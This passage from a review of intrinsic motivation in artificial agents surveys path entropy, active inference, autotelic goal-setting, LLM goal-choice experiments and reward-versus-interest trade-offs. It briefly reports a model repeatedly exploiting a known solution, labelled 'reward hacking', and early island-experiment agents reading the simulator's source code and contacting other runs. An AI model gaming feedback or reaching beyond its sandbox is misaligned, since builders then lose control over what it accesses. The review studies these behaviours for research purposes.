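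*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of these theories, also argues that explaining each goal by another leads to a regress. If a person's goal is to reach a well, a further goal must explain it, and another must explain that one. The review proposes to stop the regress with one permanent objective. Thirst is then a temporary drive that serves this objective, choosing a well is a goal that serves the thirst, and both end when the person drinks. However, any permanent objective would stop the regress, including making money, so the argument supports having a single top objective but gives no reason to choose path entropy.

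When the weight β is above zero, the agent also gets reward for outcomes it cannot predict. In one simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with β = 0, and almost all the time with α and β both at 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the latter behaviour as a basic form of altruism. That description seems generous, because a roulette wheel could have earned the agent the same kind of reward as the pet. The 2026 review describes a "grand roulette" paradox in the theory, in which a gambler who maximised path entropy would never leave a table with enough possible bets.

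### Active inference

Active inference grew out of the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory that organisms act to keep their observations unsurprising. Active inference expresses preferences as probabilities. A healthy person can expect a body temperature of about 37 °C, and treating this expectation as a preference gives the person a reason to act when the temperature falls. Keramati and Gutkin point out that their drive can be expressed in the same way. If the probability of finding an animal in state H is proportional to e raised to the power of −D(H), states with a larger drive are more surprising.

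An active inference agent compares plans, each a sequence of actions, by their expected free energy:

G = −𝔼[log₂ P(o)] − 𝔼[information gain]

where P(o) is the probability that the agent's preferences give to an observation o. The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second lowers G further when the plan will teach the agent something about the hidden state of the world. The agent favours plans with a low G.

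Suppose a robot prefers to feel warm. It can enter a room that it knows is warm, or one that is equally likely to be warm or cold. It would gain 1 bit of information by entering the unknown room and none by entering the familiar one.

| Preference for warmth, P(warm) | G for the familiar room | G for the unknown room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.74 | Stay with what it knows |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.13 | Explore |

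The rows differ only in the preference, which decides whether the robot looks curious. Preferences enter the formula only through P(o), so a builder has to choose those numbers carefully. Yet Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how to specify them. In a simulated grid, they compared strict and lenient goals, each with and without intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best at the task but learned less about how their environment worked.

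In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rewrite expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the difference between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, and ambiguity is how poorly its observations would reveal the state of the world. They compare avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where a person can see whether the keys are there.

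Da Costa and colleagues also derive the formula from physics, by assuming that the behaviour of a large organism is fully determined by its environment, as in classical mechanics. They interpret the probabilities of what will happen, given the agent's history, as the agent's preferences. This is a reasonable way to describe an existing animal, but someone building a robot has no behaviour to infer preferences from until the robot is built. They accept that the user can write an agent's goals into its model.

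Researchers also dispute whether curiosity follows from the free energy principle. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue that the natural way to extend free energy into the future discourages exploration, and that the information term therefore needs a separate justification. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) show that a designer can replace the information term with another intrinsic reward, such as empowerment, and keep much of the rest of the framework. They treat the preferences as extrinsic and mostly set them aside. Expected free energy therefore looks like the sum of an intrinsic reward and an extrinsic one, both measured in bits.

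### What the constraint does

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that in empowerment, active inference and path entropy, the agent seeks as much variety as it can within some constraint. Empowerment shows this most clearly, since it measures how varied the agent's observations can be, minus the variety its actions do not control. An active inference agent keeps its plans and expected states as varied as its preferences allow.

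Kiefer finds a hidden constraint in the path entropy formula. The model already separates the agent from its environment and counts only what happens while the agent exists. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues treat death as a single state in which nothing more happens, but physically a dead body decays and mixes with its surroundings, so its entropy rises. Without the constraint, death should therefore attract an agent that seeks entropy.

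Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could reply that they usually set β to zero, so only the entropy of the agent's actions counts, and a decaying body takes no actions. This answers the objection for most of their simulations, but it also supports Kiefer's point, because someone had to decide which events count as the agent's actions. With β above zero, a builder must also make sure the robot isn't rewarded for the many ways it could fall apart.

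To see what each constraint contributes, one can imagine removing it.

| Account | Constraint | The agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The agent's actions must determine what it observes | Values a button that lights a random colour as much as 16 buttons that each light a chosen one |
| Active inference | Observations should match the agent's preferences | Seeks information and has no reason to stay warm or fed |
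| Path entropy | The agent must go on existing and acting | Moves at random if every place offers the same actions, and ignores food |

Kiefer is probably right that empowerment, active inference and path entropy share a structure, but agents built on them can still pursue very different goals, mostly because their constraints differ. Empowerment's constraint excludes only noise. In active inference, the constraint marks particular outcomes as good, while in path entropy it marks only the endings to avoid.

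The constraints also fail in characteristic ways. The 2026 review describes a "dark room" with water, food and shelter, which an agent driven only to stay close to its preferred states would never leave. The information term gives an active inference agent a reason to look outside, but only until it knows its surroundings. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that in their setting, when the world is known and predictable, an active inference agent acts just like an ordinary agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive.

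### Where the designer's choice goes

None of these theories removes the designer's choice. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the designer chooses which quantities have set points and what those set points are. If the designer raises the set point for energy from 10 to 14, a meal that had a reward of −16 for an agent with 10 units now has a reward of +16.

In active inference, the builder chooses what the agent seeks by setting its preferences over observations. The builder can turn a reward function into preferences by making the probability of each observation proportional to 2 raised to the power of its reward. Torresan and colleagues note that researchers who test active inference on standard reinforcement learning tasks often do something similar by treating the task's reward as the agent's preferred observation.

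To use path entropy, the builder must list the terminal states, in which the agent can no longer act. As Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out, this differs from writing a reward function because a terminal state specifies only what the agent must avoid and leaves it to find its own goals. The 2026 review adds that terminal states also work differently from large penalties. An agent with an infinite penalty for dying would stay as far from danger as possible and settle into one safe routine, whereas an agent that maximises path entropy uses the whole range of safe behaviour.

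But some of the terminal states in the simulations had little to do with survival. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues declared a cart with a hinged pole dead if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track. Their agent swung the pole from side to side, while an agent rewarded for staying alive kept it nearly upright. They also declared a four-legged robot dead if its torso touched the ground or rose too high, though a real robot might get up after a fall. The same method would make a robot avoid the carpet if its builder listed the carpet as a terminal state.

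The defenders' best reply is that an organism's constraints are not arbitrary. Keramati and Gutkin observe that an animal whose temperature rises above 45 °C can never return to normal. They treat the set points as parameters that evolution has adjusted. Kiefer describes an organism's preferences as a model of the states it must stay in to persist. The 2026 review explains thirst, pain and fatigue as warnings that keep an animal away from irreversible damage.

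This reply is strong for animals, but survival doesn't explain everything they do. Keramati and Gutkin point out that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. Survival also leaves most choices open. For example, an animal's temperature limits don't determine which of two safe valleys it should explore.

The reply is weaker for robots, but some of it still applies even if only living things have motives in the full sense. A builder can ask whether a limit would still hold after someone deleted it from the program. An overheated motor would still burn out, while the cart would carry on with its pole at 37 degrees. A robot with a flat battery would still stop, though its owner could recharge it, so the builder has to decide whether to count that as death or a pause.

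## Let the agent set its own goals

An autotelic agent generates its own goals and chooses which ones to practise. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, took the word from the Greek for "self" and "end". The agent decides beforehand what it will try to bring about, such as a ball in the far corner of a room, and afterwards checks whether it succeeded. A curious agent doesn't need such goals, because it collects reward for whatever surprises or teaches it.

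### Goal-setting as autonomy

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, hold that autonomy means generating one's own goals, which an agent either can or cannot do. Engineers often call an agent autonomous if it works without help, but Luck and colleagues think this confuses autonomy with independence. Someone who asks a colleague to help with a paper depends on that colleague, but is still autonomous because writing the paper was their own idea.

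They use "agent" for anything that serves a goal, so a knife is an agent while someone cuts a steak with it. The knife's goal comes from the person. If every goal came from someone else, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own goals. These agents generate goals from motivations. Greed is a motivation because it gives a reason to act without specifying what to achieve, whereas robbing a bank is a goal. Each motivation has a strength, which may rise and fall as hunger does. The agent searches a repository of known goals for those that would best satisfy its motivations.

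This definition makes autonomy rather easy to achieve. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stores two goals, cleaning and recharging, and has a "hunger" number that rises as its battery drains until the robot picks recharging. The robot seems to meet the definition, although its designer wrote both goals and the rule for the number. Luck and colleagues accept that designers can guide an autonomous agent by choosing its motivations. A builder can still use their idea, but has to ask who supplied each part of a goal as well as who picked it.

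### One round of practice

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

where z is a compact description of the goal, such as a list of numbers or a sentence, and R is a function that scores how well the agent has achieved it. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, give the example of a wheeled robot that can push a ball. The description z specifies how far the ball should move and in which direction. One possible score is

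r = e^(−d²)

where d is the distance between the movement the robot intended and the one it produced. A perfect push scores 1, and a push that is off by one unit scores 0.37.

A round of practice goes like this:

1. The robot observes its situation and picks a goal, say to move the ball 2 units to the right. The engineer has already decided what kinds of goal there are, in this case movements of the ball.
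2. The robot acts on a policy that takes the goal as an input along with the state, so one policy can produce different actions for different goals. The engineer fixes which movements the robot can make and how it learns.
3. The robot scores the result. If the ball moves only 1 unit to the right, the score is 0.37. In simple autotelic agents, the engineer writes the scoring function.
4. The robot reuses the attempt for other goals. The same push would have scored 1 if the goal had been to move the ball 1 unit, so the robot now knows how to do that. The engineer programs this step, which researchers call hindsight learning.
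5. The robot updates its policy and its preferences among goals. Suppose its average score has risen from 0.3 to 0.5 for nearby targets, but has stayed at 0.95 for easy ones and at 0 for targets beyond the wall. A robot that follows learning progress will practise the nearby targets. The engineer has decided that progress is what makes a goal worth choosing.

The last step matters because the robot doesn't know in advance which goals are possible. It might pick a target 100 units away when the ball can only move within a 10 by 10 square. It makes no progress on that goal, so it soon turns to others.

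An agent could learn up to four things about goals: how to describe them, which ones exist, which to choose and how to score them. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it chooses its own goals, even if engineers supplied the other three. More advanced agents learn more of these. RIG, for example, learns its own descriptions of goals from camera images.

Whether an agent counts as autotelic also depends on where one draws its boundary. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, selects how much weight to give curiosity and the game score at the start of each episode. Its designers did not describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if the selecting mechanism counts as part of the agent, even though the program is unchanged. Barto and Şimşek's redrawn diagram made all reward internal in much the same way. Saying that an agent chooses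 its own goals may therefore mean only that the program that chooses them runs on the same computer as the rest of the agent.

### A robot with two joysticks

Forestier and colleagues tried the method on a real humanoid robot, using one arm with four joints. For each attempt, the robot chose 32 numbers that determined a five-second movement. Two joysticks were within reach. One did nothing, and the other steered a second, smaller robot that could hit a tennis ball. The ball's speed controlled the brightness of some lights, and the ball made a sound when it touched the edge of its arena.

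To make a sound on purpose, the humanoid had to use its hand to move the joystick, the joystick to move the small robot, and the small robot to move the ball. A robot that moved at random would rarely manage this. The engineers did not tell the humanoid that some objects were tools for moving others. They also included things it could not affect, such as two simulated objects that wandered like a cat and a dog.

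The robot chose a group of goals based on its recent progress, and then a goal within that group. It learned increasingly complex skills, building on simpler ones. Practising several kinds of goal could also teach it the complex skills more efficiently than practising only those skills, because it often learned how to achieve one goal from a failed attempt at another.

The robot chose which goals to practise and when, but the engineers defined the spaces of possible goals by providing the mathematical operations that produced a scoring function for each goal. The robot could not have chosen to spell a word with the joysticks, because its goal spaces contained no goal of that kind.

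### Goals in words

Language models loosen this restriction, since a sentence can describe almost any goal. They also make choosing a goal harder, because an agent with thousands of possible goals cannot practise each one often enough to measure its progress. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language-model agent to predict its own learning progress, including on goals it has never tried. The agent mastered every goal in a test world called Little-Zoo, where earlier methods failed unless experts gave them a lot of extra information. The goals still came from the test world, so the agent only chose which ones to practise.

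In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let the model write the goals too. They started from a standard method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and action, and enabled the model to generate its own tasks. The engineer no longer has to list the possible goals, but still decides that the agent will set goals.

Other researchers ask a language model which problems would be interesting for an agent to work on. They assume that the model has learned from human writing what people find interesting.

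### Brewing potions

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models choose goals as people do. They compared 175 people with five models in a game with six potions. Players had to discover the recipe for each potion, which was two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some recipes shared a hidden structure, so solving one could help with another.

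After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, players had 144 rounds in which they chose a potion, tried some ingredients, and saw whether the flask filled. They then took a surprise test on every potion. People got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so Molinaro and colleagues regard their efforts to learn as largely intrinsic. Each model played a text version 50 times, with a record of all its earlier rounds in the prompt.

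| Player | Success when choosing freely | Success on the test | Chose the same potion as in the last round | Variety of choices (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 2.18 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.29 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 2.03 |

The last column gives the entropy of each player's choices, converted to bits. A player who chose all six potions equally often would score 2.58.

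GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept using it. This filled a lot of flasks, but its median test score was about 17%, which is what a player who knows one recipe in six gets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stayed with the first potion on the list without finding its recipe. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to predict human choices, changed potions more often than people did and learned little. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people, although its runs differed from one another less than people did.

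These differences mostly persisted when the experiment changed. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step before each choice, it repeated potions even more often, 98% of the time. Telling models that they were university students in a psychology study had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often when acrobatic moves replaced the potions, but still kept repeating one goal. A later model, GPT-5.4, played on a website like the one people had used and repeated its last choice 84% of the time, often regardless of whether that choice had worked.

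In a separate game about filling nets with sea animals, people tended to stick with one animal after it had stopped being the best choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B showed a similar bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a far stronger one, changing animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and once in each of those.

Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour in the potion game as a form of reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That may be too harsh, because the prompt asked which potion the model would like to create and then told it whether it had succeeded, but gave it no reason to learn the other recipes. Repeating a known recipe is the best way to fill as many flasks as possible. In Deterding and colleagues' terms for competence, GPT-5 chose as if satisfaction came from performing well, while people's choices were closer to seeking growth.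 The growth formula doesn't fit people perfectly, since many of them rehearsed recipes they already knew.

The result is a good reason to check any goals a model chooses on people's behalf. It is weaker evidence about whether models can be curious, because the game offered only six goals and a clear signal of success.

### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents much more freedom. They connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire. The agent read text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. It had no task or score.

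Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours alone on their own copy of the island. Every hour, a program cleared each agent's conversation and reset the island. Only the agent's files remained, including a diary and notes on what it had learned.

The agents did receive some direction. A file named SOUL.md described each agent as naturally curious, easily bored, and fond of exploring and learning. The model often ended its turn, and each time a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The instructions were minimal, as Cloos and colleagues say, in that they named no activity, but SOUL.md gave the agents traits that would lead them to find one.

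All the agents started from the same position, but they spent their time differently. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, bowled with the rock, and built a heart as a memorial after accidentally throwing the ring into the sea. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures on the ground. Some agents rested, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

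Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play that they took from classic writing on the subject:

- **Rules of the agent's own.** Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** Agent 12 drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its list of earlier ones so as not to repeat itself.
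- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in it as the hour hand.
- **Goals held lightly and pursued for their own sake.** Agent 1 took a farewell walk among scattered blocks that it knew the next reset would remove.

Cloos and colleagues also had a language model score the first ten hours of each run for these signs. Agents running on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as those running on Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. They instructed the scoring model to count only actions with visible results on the island, so an agent could not raise its score by talking about play. They leave open whether any of the agents enjoyed themselves.

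### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four tasks that nobody had mentioned before, with an hour for each. They compared these agents with 13 others that had the same model and instructions but no experience of the island.

| Task | Experienced agents | Inexperienced agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 62% built more than two | 15% built more than two |
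| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent had to know that the rock produces new cubes when it lands hard enough. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered this.

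The model had not changed, so anything the agents had learned must have been in their files. To check this, Cloos and colleagues deleted specific knowledge from three agents' notes and ran each edited agent five times on every task. Without its notes on breaking the rock, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, but did as well as before on the other tasks. Without its notes on throwing a block in mid-jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 1 minute to land a block on the Spire. It then put more objects on the Spire than before, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

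Agent 7 had falsely noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted the note. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it advised its future self not to waste time trying. That note probably explains why it started drawing. An agent that sets its own goals can only choose goals it believes are possible, so one false belief can rule out a whole class of them.

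These are convincing tests of whether the notes passed on skills. They don't show that play is an especially good way to learn, because the comparison agents had spent no time on the island. Agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned exercises might have done as well or better. While playing, six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher. The designers had not planned this effect. It came from a rule that another AI system added while writing the simulator's code.

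### Whose idea was it to play?

The agents may have set their own goals, imitated human writing about curious people, or done what the prompts suggested. More than one of these could be true.

To test whether the agents were only following the description in SOUL.md, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full instructions to ten agents running on other models, five on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6. These agents did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The file therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the play, although the ten agents also ran in different coding assistants, which may have affected the result.

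Other prompts may still have influenced the agents. The five without the file had note templates with instructions to record techniques, hypotheses, and what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which is a strong hint to experiment. The requests to continue matter even more. Cloos and colleagues found that without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The program on the island prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped, unlike the experimenter in the psychologists' free-choice test. The prompts probably explain why the agents kept doing things for 30 hours, but not why they chose bowling or constellations.

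Imitation explains those choices better, because basketball, sundials and memorials all come from human culture. Cloos and colleagues reply, correctly, that the agents cannot merely have replayed memorised examples, because the island was new to them and they learned things there that later helped them. But an agent can imitate without replaying examples. An actor playing a castaway on a real island for a month would also learn where the paths were. The tests of learning therefore cannot distinguish a curious agent from one playing a curious character.

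In an earlier experiment, training seemed to strongly affect what a model does when free to choose. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and gave them only a memory and a way to message a human operator. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In every run, GPT-5 and o3 started projects, such as an algorithm based on ant trails, while Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and model design. Some consistency was to be expected, because each model had only three runs and the settings allowed little randomness. The prompt also wasn't neutral, since it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration".

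A disposition that comes from training is not necessarily fake, any more than one that comes from evolution is. Children's games also copy adult life. The potion game is evidence against the simplest version of the imitation theory, since most models did not choose goals as people do, despite having learned from human text, even when prompted to act like a student. A defender of the theory could answer that human writing contains many stories about exploring islands but few records of people choosing potions in a laboratory.

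The best evidence that the agents set their own goals is that one of them rejected an apparent success. Nobody had asked Agent 10 to juggle, but it wanted to keep two blocks in the air by throwing and catching them in turn. Its program reported 50 cycles without a drop in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so most of its "catches" must have been blocks it had grabbed again before they left its reach. With nobody there to point out the mistake, it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

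In the notation of Colas and colleagues, agent 10 supplied both z and R, then corrected R when it didn't match what the agent was trying to do. The robot with the joysticks could not have done this, because engineers had written its scoring functions. In this sense, juggling was the agent's own goal, even if the idea came from human writing and a program had told the agent to continue.

It is less clear whether the agent had any motive for setting goals apart from the prompts. Researchers cannot settle this from the agent's own explanations, because they would also need to test whether a model reports its motivation accurately. They could test the motive more directly by no longer asking agents to continue and letting them end the session without penalty. They could also replace SOUL.md with a file describing a placid agent that likes to rest. If agents kept building and experimenting in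 both cases, compliance would be a much weaker explanation.

Giving an agent this freedom makes its choices harder to explain and control. The formula for learning progress explains why the joystick robot chose a goal, but nobody wrote a formula for how agent 10 chose juggling. In early runs without a sealed environment, some agents read the simulator's source code, and some began interacting with other runs. An agent may invent goals that its builder would not have allowed, so the builder has to restrict what it can reach.

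## Weigh inner motives against pay, effort and control

An agent that sets its own goals usually also has a task from its owner, such as fetching a parcel or winning a game. The builder has to decide how much weight to give the agent's intrinsic motivation when it competes with that task.

The usual method is to add the two kinds of reward:

r = r_ext + w × r_int

where r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and w is a weight. Suppose option A pays 1.0 and has an intrinsic reward of 0.1, while option B pays 0.4 and has an intrinsic reward of 0.9.

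| Weight | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.85 | A |
| 0.75 | 1.075 | 1.075 | Either |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.30 | B |

An agent that chooses B gives up 0.6 in pay for 0.8 in interest, so it prefers B only when the weight on interest, w, is above 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an equivalent formula, λr_int + (1 − λ)r_ext, where the threshold is λ = 3/7, or about 0.43. Effort is subtracted from the total, so if B takes 0.2 more effort than A, the agent chooses B only when w is above 1.

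### Setting the weight

A builder can try several weights and keep the one that works best on the task. Singh, Lewis and colleagues automated this kind of search for their simulated bird. Zheng, Oh and Singh had a program adjust the intrinsic reward during training to increase the extrinsic reward. Agent57 chooses its own weight.

All these methods use the agent's performance at something else, such as eating or winning, to judge the weight. They cannot help a builder who wants the agent to explore for its own sake, because there is no such score to tune against, so the builder has to decide how much weight to give interest.

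The right weight also depends on units. If a game multiplies all its scores by ten, w has to be ten times larger to have the same effect. A fixed weight can also lose influence over time, because rewards such as learning progress shrink as the agent learns. Dividing the intrinsic reward by its recent average size would prevent this, but it would also magnify the small intrinsic rewards that remain once the agent knows its world.

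If intrinsic reward has too little weight, the agent may keep returning to the same few places and never find the extrinsic reward. Its task score then stays at zero, as happened to most early agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Too much weight w on the intrinsic reward produces an agent that is always busy but doesn't finish its work. This can happen even when the intrinsic reward at each step is small. Suppose finishing a job gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial, while watching a noisy screen gives an intrinsic reward of 0.02 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward from watching the screen is 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 before weighting. The agent will finish the job only if w is below 0.5.

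### Do motives add up?

Adding an agent's intrinsic reward to its pay implies that pay leaves interest unchanged. An agent that is paid to do puzzles should, once the pay stops, do as many as it did before the pay began. Many psychologists in the 1960s expected the same of people, and Edward Deci tested this in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971).

*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes an experiment by Deci in which 24 students fitted blocks together to match pictured shapes in three sessions on separate days. Each session included an eight-minute free-choice break, when students could read magazines instead of working on the puzzles. In the second session, Deci offered one group $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told that group the money had run out.

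Both groups spent less time on the puzzles in the last break than in the first, but the drop was larger in the group Deci had paid. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant. In another experiment, he paid a team of four student journalists 50 cents for each headline they wrote. After the payments stopped, their speed improved less than that of an unpaid team. A third experiment used praise instead of money, and the students who received it stayed interested in the puzzles while the others lost some interest.

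These samples were very small. Ryan and colleagues, who defend Deci's theory, accept that a leading journal would probably not publish such "relatively shaky findings" today. But other researchers found similar effects. In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some children a "good player award" for drawing, and days later those children drew less than children who had not heard of an award. Warneken and Tomasello reported in 2008 that toddlers who received a toy for helping an adult were later less likely to help than toddlers who received praise or no response.

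Deci proposed that a reward has two aspects. It can control people, so that they come to see the reward as the cause of what they do, which reduces their intrinsic motivation. It can also inform them that they are good at something, which increases their intrinsic motivation. This fits his later finding that people did not lose interest when he paid them only for turning up.

In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another.

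| What people received | Effect on free-choice behaviour | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A reward for completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 | Not significant |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

They also found that tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children's motivation than to college students'.

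Researchers had already been arguing about these effects for years. In 1994, Cameron and Pierce concluded from a meta-analysis that the undermining effect was minimal and made little difference to schools. Eisenberger and Cameron called it a myth in 1996. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed. According to Ryan and colleagues, the critics had used wrong numbers and put some studies in the wrong categories. They consider the question settled, but other researchers kept returning to it. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) reports nine earlier meta-analyses and instead examines how interest and incentives together affect the quality and quantity of people's work.

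The evidence suggests that when people expect a tangible reward for doing something interesting, they tend to do somewhat less of it once the reward stops. The effect on their self-reported interest is less than half as large. This doesn't show that pay is ineffective while it lasts, and Deci never claimed it was.

Deci's result does show that a simple sum leaves something out as a description of people. An artificial agent built on the sum would not normally behave as Deci's students did, although it could seem to. For example, a robot rewarded for learning progress might practise more while it also received an external reward, learn all it could, and then lose interest. To test for undermining, an experimenter would have to give robots the same amount of practice with and without the external reward.

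### What an agent can infer from an offer of pay

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain how pay could reduce later effort without assuming that anybody dislikes it. Their model has an agent, such as a child or employee, and a principal, such as a parent or manager. The principal knows something about the task that the agent doesn't, and the agent tries to work it out from what she offers. The agent works if

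θ(V + b) ≥ ĉ

where θ is the probability of success, V is what success is worth to the agent without a bonus, b is the bonus for success, and ĉ is the agent's estimate of what the effort will cost. A larger bonus makes the left side larger, but it may also raise ĉ.

Suppose success is certain and the inner benefit is 4. The cost is 2 with probability 0.7 or 8 with probability 0.3, so the agent expects a cost of 3.8 and would work unpaid. The principal then offers a bonus of 5, which the agent takes as proof that the cost is 8.

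| Stage | Benefit | Expected cost | Does the agent work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 4 | 3.8 | Yes |
| While the bonus lasts | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| After the bonus ends | 4 | 8 | No |

If the agent had learned nothing from the offer, it would still expect a cost of 3.8 and would go back to working unpaid.

The agent in the example is willing to work for nothing, so the example gives no reason to pay it. In the full model, the agent also has a private signal about the task. For example, a friend might tell the agent whether the task is hard, and be right 80% of the time. If the friend says it is hard, the agent expects a cost of about 5.8 and will refuse to work unpaid.

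The principal doesn't know what the friend said, but she knows whether the task is hard. If it is, there is an 80% chance that the friend told the agent it was hard, compared with 20% if it is easy. She therefore has more reason to offer a bonus for a hard task, which is why the agent can take an offer as a sign that the task is hard. Without the private signal, she could predict exactly how the agent would respond to any offer. Bénabou and Tirole show that her best offer would be the same however hard the task was, so the agent would learn nothing from it.

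The agent cannot treat the lack of a bonus offer as proof that the task is easy, because a principal with a hard task would then offer nothing and save her money. Suppose the work is worth 8 to her and the only bonus she can offer is 5. She should then offer it about 71% of the time when the task is hard, and never when it is easy. An agent that has heard the task is hard but receives no offer should work about 22% of the time.

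One objection is that the agent will find out how hard the task is by doing it, with or without a bonus. Bénabou and Tirole reply that the difficulty may vary from day to day, so doing the task once doesn't show how hard it will be the next time. The bonus may also reveal something that takes years to discover, such as how much an education is worth.

They add that an observer could easily misread the effect of pay. Because principals offer the largest bonuses for the least attractive tasks, bonuses may go together with low effort. The observer might conclude that pay discourages people even while they receive it, although in the model it makes them more willing to work.

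The theory also predicts that pay will do harm only if the principal knows something the agent doesn't, which is more likely with a child at school than with an adult in a standard job. For pay to do harm, she must also be more inclined to offer it when what she knows is discouraging. A manager who receives performance pay along with a new division to run will probably take the pay as a sign of trust. An unexpected reward after good work can also encourage the agent, because it shows that someone valued the result.

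This account is convincing for some offers, but it fits Deci's puzzle experiment less well. His students had spent a session on the puzzles before he mentioned money, so they could learn little from the offer about whether they enjoyed the puzzles. Toddlers also seem unlikely to work out why an adult is giving them a toy.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't make this inference because it receives the bonus as a number and has no representation of why somebody chose it. To reproduce the effect, a builder would have to give the agent a model of the person who sets the bonus.

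### The value of having options

An agent that weighs autonomy against pay needs a number for autonomy too. One approach is to ask how much an agent should prefer a larger menu of options. In 1979, the economist David Kreps proposed that people value flexibility because they don't know what they will want later. In his model, the value of a menu M is

V(M) = Σ p(s) × max over x in M of u(x, s)

where s is a possible future state of the person's tastes, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is what option x would be worth in that state.

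Suppose a robot must pack today for tomorrow's practice, and it is equally likely to want to practise throwing or stacking. A ball will be worth 10 for throwing and 2 for stacking, while a block will be worth 4 for throwing and 6 for stacking. Packing only the ball is worth 6 on average, and packing only the block is worth 5. Packing both is worth (10 + 6)/2 = 8, so the flexibility adds 2 over packing only the ball. A second, identical ball would add nothing, because the value of packing several items depends only on the one the robot ends up using.

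Pattanaik and Xu looked for a way to measure freedom itself. In 1990, they proposed three axioms for ranking menus:

1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom, because none of them leaves any choice.
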